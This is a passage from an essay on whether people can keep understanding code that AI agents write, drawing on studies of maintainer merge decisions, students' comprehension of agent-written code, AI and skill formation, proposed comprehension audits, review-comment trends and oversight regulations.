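Both fear that programs will grow while the people responsible for them understand them less. Laycock doubts that compulsory review prevents this, and the rise in silent approvals at the company that doubled its output supports her doubt. She wants engineers to "understand systems, not diffs". But a design session teaches people the system they agreed on, which may differ from the one the agent builds. A team could agree that the first people on the list pay the leftover cents and still merge a version of `split` that loses those cents.

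Neither Houck nor Laycock measures what people learn from review or from working in pairs. There is some evidence that the conversations Laycock relies on are becoming rarer. In *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026), a survey that compares programming with and without AI, developers reported talking through problems with peers less when they used AI. They also reported having less control over the design and more often losing track of what their code was supposed to do. A team that replaces review with pairing will probably have to schedule the pairing.

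### A correct function that can stop the server

Some faults break no stated requirement. This version of `split` hands out one cent at a time:

```
def split(total, n):
    shares = [0] * n
    for cent in range(total):
        shares[cent % n] += 1
    return shares
```

For 100 cents and three people, the code returns 34, 33 and 33. It passes all four rules in the property-based test and matches the old C function on every ordinary bill. An agent could also prove that the code meets the formal specification, which has no speed requirement.

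The function takes one step for every cent. The test never generates a bill above $1,000, so it finishes almost at once. A total of ten billion cents would keep the server busy for many minutes, and anyone who can enter such a total could delay the restaurant's payments.

A programmer reading these five lines might well ask why they don't just divide. The team could then set a maximum total or a time limit, which a machine could enforce from then on. In cases like this, a team learns which rule it was missing by reading the code.

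But reading is an unreliable way to find security holes. In experiments by Braz and colleagues, reviewers were much less likely to notice vulnerabilities when they hadn't been asked to look for them. A review agent might also notice the loop. The case for human readers is stronger for faults of structure and style, because maintainers have to decide what code they are willing to maintain.

### Patches that maintainers would send back

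*Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), by the evaluation group METR, found that project maintainers would not merge roughly half of the AI-written patches that passed the benchmark's tests. Four maintainers of three open-source Python projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches, most of which had passed the tests, and 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. They didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each patch. They accepted only 68% of the human-written patches, and METR adjusted its finding for this baseline.

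Maintainers gave three main reasons for rejecting the patches in that half: the patch didn't solve the problem, it broke other code, or its quality was poor. Better tests could have caught many faults of the first two kinds. Poor quality, such as verbose code or code that ignores the project's conventions, is harder to test for. It also became a more prominent reason for rejection as models improved. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 Opus, the share of patches that maintainers accepted barely rose, but many more patches failed only on quality.

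The 68% baseline weakens the case for treating a maintainer's judgment as the standard. If all 47 human-written patches were good, these reviewers wrongly rejected 32% of them, a false-alarm rate f far above the 5% we assumed earlier for a careful reviewer. With so few patches, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 45%. Many of the disagreements were over details, since maintainers rated about 85% of the human-written patches as at least four fifths of the way to acceptable.

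The agents were also at a disadvantage in the experiment because they had only one attempt and couldn't respond to comments as a colleague would. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025.

FrontierCode, a benchmark from Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, tests newer models on a similar question. According to Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode*, more than 20 open-source developers created tasks from projects they maintain and spent over 40 hours on each task. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* explains that the grading combines hidden tests with criteria written by a maintainer. The criteria cover correct behavior, damage to existing features, clean style and the project's conventions.

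The reference solutions in Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) change 89% more lines on average than those in version 1.1. The six models Cognition compares scored 47% to 55% on version 1.1 and 24% to 46% on version 2.0. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 had the best score in Anthropic's own comparison, at 49.1%.

A solution that fails any blocking criterion scores zero, and the others get a weighted share of the points. An average score of 49.1% is therefore not the share of changes that maintainers would merge. Because no solution can score above 100%, at least 49.1% of them must have met every blocking criterion, and the real share is probably higher. Even so, the best available agents often fall short of what a maintainer expects.

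FrontierCode also shows that maintainers can write many of these expectations as criteria for automated grading. Fitness functions depend on this too. But few teams would spend 40 hours writing criteria for an ordinary change, and a maintainer who reads the code can apply an expectation that nobody has written down.

### What people know about code an agent wrote

*(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people understand a program after an agent has written it for them. In the study, 54 computer science students built a web game, a variant of tic-tac-toe on a five-by-five board. They were randomly assigned either a coding agent or a chatbot. The agent edited the student's files and offered each edit for approval. The chatbot couldn't see the student's code and offered only general snippets of up to five lines, so the student had to put the program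 together.

The students had up to 50 minutes and didn't know that questions would follow. They then answered 12 questions about their own code without being able to look at it, apart from the snippets in the questions:

| Question | Right answers with the agent | Right answers with the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Which of these names appear in your code? | 70% | 79% |
| Which of these two equivalent snippets is yours? | 59% | 96% |
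| What is this part of your code for? | 63% | 86% |
| What would happen if this part changed? | 74% | 75% |

Guessing would give 50% on the second question, so students who had used the agent could barely recognize their own code. The two groups did equally well on the last question. Balepur and colleagues suggest that this question may have been too easy, or that people who work with agents still understand how a website behaves without understanding its code. If the second explanation is right, it somewhat supports Laycock's view that people can understand a system without studying every diff.

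Working code was a poor sign of understanding among students who used the agent. Those who knew little about web programming produced games about as accurate as those of more skilled students, but understood the code less well. Students who reported understanding their code less also tended to score lower, so they had some sense of how well they understood it. An approver who wants a change to merge may be less frank about not understanding it than students who had no reason to hide it.

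Students in the agent group accepted or rejected the agent's edits, so their results also give a hint of what reading provides. Those who accepted edits one file at a time answered 78% of the questions correctly, compared with 66% for those who accepted everything at once and 62% for those who let edits through by sending the next request. Students who used the chatbot averaged about 84%. Reading may preserve much, but not all, of the understanding that comes from writing code. But only seven students worked file by file, and they had done better on a quiz before the experiment, so they might have understood more anyway.

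### Whether the code is harder to maintain

In the second part of the experiment, all students had 20 minutes to add a new way to win, colored symbols and a reset button, with help only from the chatbot. If weaker understanding makes code harder to maintain, the students who had used the agent earlier should have struggled.

They did about as well as the others. The estimated difference was 4 percentage points in their favor, with a 95% confidence interval from 16 points worse to 24 points better. The difference is not statistically significant, but the interval is too wide to rule out a considerable penalty.

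Balepur and colleagues estimated how the effect of the agent broke down:

better starting code (+18) + weaker understanding (−20) + everything else (+6) ≈ +4 points

On this account, the agent helped students by leaving them with a more complete game, but hurt them by leaving them less able to change it. This breakdown relies on correlations between students' scores, so other differences among the students could explain part of it. The same students also did the follow-up task minutes later, whereas real maintenance often falls to someone else months later, when the agent's head start matters less and the missing knowledge may matter more.

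The subjects were students, and the agent ran on GPT-4.1, now an old model. At the company that doubled its output, AI-authored changes also didn't seem to need extra repairs in the two weeks after they merged. Neither result covers enough time to show whether a team can still maintain a program after years of not reading its code.

### Losing the skill to read

A team that reads only exceptional changes needs people who can still read them well. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, studied how AI affects how programmers learn such skills. They asked 52 Python programmers, over half of whom had at least seven years of coding experience, to complete two tasks with Trio, a library for running several operations at once. None of them had used Trio before. A randomly chosen half had an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio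 without AI.

The programmers with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and the others averaged 67%, according to a summary by Anthropic, where Tamkin works. The paper also gives a difference of 4.15 points out of 27, which is closer to 15 percentage points. The AI group wasn't significantly faster. The gap was widest on questions about debugging and narrowest on questions about reading code. Shen and Tamkin think the programmers without AI learned to debug because they ran into more errors and had to solve them.

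How people used the assistant seemed to matter a lot. Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the sessions and sorted the programmers into six groups. The four who left all the coding to the AI averaged 39% on the quiz. Two others also had the AI write the code but then asked it questions until they understood the result, and they averaged 86%. Programmers who asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors averaged 65%. These groups are tiny, and Shen and Tamkin defined them after the fact, but the results suggest that people can learn from code they didn't write if they try to understand it.

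The session took about an hour and involved an unfamiliar library, so it can't show whether an experienced reviewer who stops reading code gradually loses the ability. The more immediate risk is to new engineers, who may never develop the judgment that review by exception requires.

### Auditing the people instead of the code

A team that wants to keep its understanding of its code without reading every change could test that understanding directly. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes this for companies that develop the most advanced AI, where agents now write most of the code. It quotes an Anthropic employee who describes days when everything breaks and "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

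An independent auditor with access to the company's systems chooses a contribution, such as a completed experiment or a change to how a model is trained. One contribution can include many pull requests or hundreds of agent runs. The auditor studies the contribution without telling the people responsible, then calls them to a meeting at short notice so they have little time to prepare.

In the meeting, which might last up to 90 minutes, the contributors explain what their work does, why they designed it that way and how it can fail. They may use AI to find and display files, but not to answer questions. They also have to point out anything they learned only after finishing the work, because the audit covers what they understood when they accepted the result.

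At least one contributor must be able to answer questions about each important aspect, but no single person has to know everything. The standard is highest for the design, the behavior of the code and the process that produced it. Contributors don't have to explain why a neural network behaves as it does if no one else in the industry can.

A contribution can pass, pass on condition that the contributors fill certain gaps by a deadline, or fail. If it fails, development stops, and the company may not release anything that depends on it until the auditors have confirmed that someone understands it. After repeated failures, a whole department can lose its right to release and have to withdraw earlier releases. Contributors can appeal, and managers may not hold a failure against them in performance reviews.

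An auditor might ask what happens to the leftover cent when three people share 100 cents under the agent's first version of `split`. Someone who had read the function's two lines could work out that the cent disappears, but someone who knew only that the tests passed probably couldn't answer. The function would then be on hold even though no check had failed.

Most contributions would never face an audit, but if 25% of them would fail one, 17 randomly chosen audits have a 99% chance of exposing at least one failure, by the same formula as for randomly generated tests. If only 5% would fail, the same chance requires 90 audits. In a company with 500 contributions a quarter, of which 125 would fail, 17 audits would expose only about four of the failures. That could be enough to show that people are losing track of their work, but most of the contributions that nobody understands would still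 go through. The audits might also encourage people to study work that an auditor never chooses, since people who feel accountable for how they use automation tend to check it more.

Nobody has tried comprehension audits yet. Auditors would need about as much expertise as the people they question, and those who depend on the company for income or access might be lenient. Bodkin and colleagues therefore want a separate board to oversee the auditors, and ideally a rule that companies can't choose their own. The audits test understanding rather than correctness, so a contributor could pass by fluently explaining a bad design. They could also be too expensive for ordinary software companies, and Bodkin and colleagues leave a cheaper version to later research.

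### The same comments spread over more code

Bodkin and colleagues also examined more than 2,000 repositories from 224 organizations with open-source AI projects for signs that people are paying less attention to code. For changes that a person had reviewed, they divided the number of human comments on particular lines by the number of lines changed. By June 2026, changes with signs of AI use received comments at 36% of the rate from early 2024, before coding agents were common.

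Reviewers may still have written about as many comments in total, even though they wrote fewer per line. Regular contributors whose work showed signs of AI use submitted a median of about three times as much code as in early 2024. At 36% of the comments per line, that comes to roughly 1.1 times as many comments. This calculation is rough because the figures come from slightly different sets of changes, but it fits the company that doubled its output, where each reviewer kept commenting on about three changes a month.

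The rate also fell to 46% for changes without signs of AI use. AI authorship therefore can't be the whole explanation unless many of those changes were AI-written too, which is possible because the researchers could detect AI only when it left a trace. Automatic tools may also have taken over small corrections that people used to write as comments.

The share of changes that a person reviewed was more stable, staying near 80% for changes without signs of AI and typically about eight percentage points lower for changes with them. That gap disappeared when each contributor counted equally. The exception was a group of 42 accounts that submitted hundreds of changes a quarter, where the share fell from about half in early 2024 to below 30% by 2026.

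### What an approver can answer for

Anyone can accept the blame for a change without knowing what is in it, but it is harder to explain why the change was safe to release, or what to do when it fails, without that knowledge. Bodkin and colleagues consider approval meaningless if the approver doesn't understand what they are approving, but a person can understand some important things about a program without reading its code.

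The healthcare operator whom Ferris and Bonilla studied decided which changes went live and which lessons the agents carried over into later sessions, without reading all of the platform's code. The agents had no access to real patient data. She could explain why she had released a new scheduling page by describing what she wanted from it and what happened when she tried it. But when it came to whether the backups worked, she could only repeat what the monitors reported, and some of them were checking the wrong thing.

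Ferris and Bonilla conclude that she didn't have to follow every technical decision, but she did need to know what each check had covered, what its result could prove, and what would happen as a consequence. By that standard, someone who has approved the four rules for `split` and seen them pass can vouch that the shares add up on the bills in the test. They can't vouch for how the function handles a bill of ten billion cents, because no rule or result concerned its speed. Recording only that they "reviewed" the change would imply that they know more than they do.

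### What rules on oversight require

Existing rules on AI rarely require anyone to read code. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that their overseers can understand what the systems can and can't do. Bodkin and colleagues note that the article doesn't specify how much understanding is enough. Even if the Act counted coding agents as high-risk, an overseer could understand an agent's general limits without knowing what it wrote on a particular day.

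Anthropic and OpenAI are both certified under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. Its auditors check whether a company has the right management processes, but not whether the staff understand what they are building. American bank regulators expect banks to document and check the models they use, but their 2026 guidance excludes generative AI and agents because the technology is too new.

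People in other professions, such as nuclear operators and pilots, must prove what they know by passing examinations before they can work. Bodkin and colleagues point out that those examinations cover machines whose principles engineers understand well, while the makers of advanced AI models still only partly understand them. That difficulty applies much less to ordinary software, since a person who takes the time can explain exactly what a payment function does.

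Hora and Robbes, whom Rahman and colleagues cite, found AI policies in 118 of the 1,000 most popular open-source projects on GitHub. Of these policies, 78% allowed AI-assisted contributions, 51% required contributors to disclose them, and 74% required some human involvement, which can mean much less than reading every line. Some projects also make contributors responsible for understanding, checking and maintaining whatever they submit.

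A signature can't prove that a contributor understands the change. A maintainer could find out more by asking one or two questions an auditor would ask, such as who pays the extra cent. That takes a few minutes, but the contributor might get the answer from an agent, and the maintainer has to know the program well enough to notice a wrong answer.
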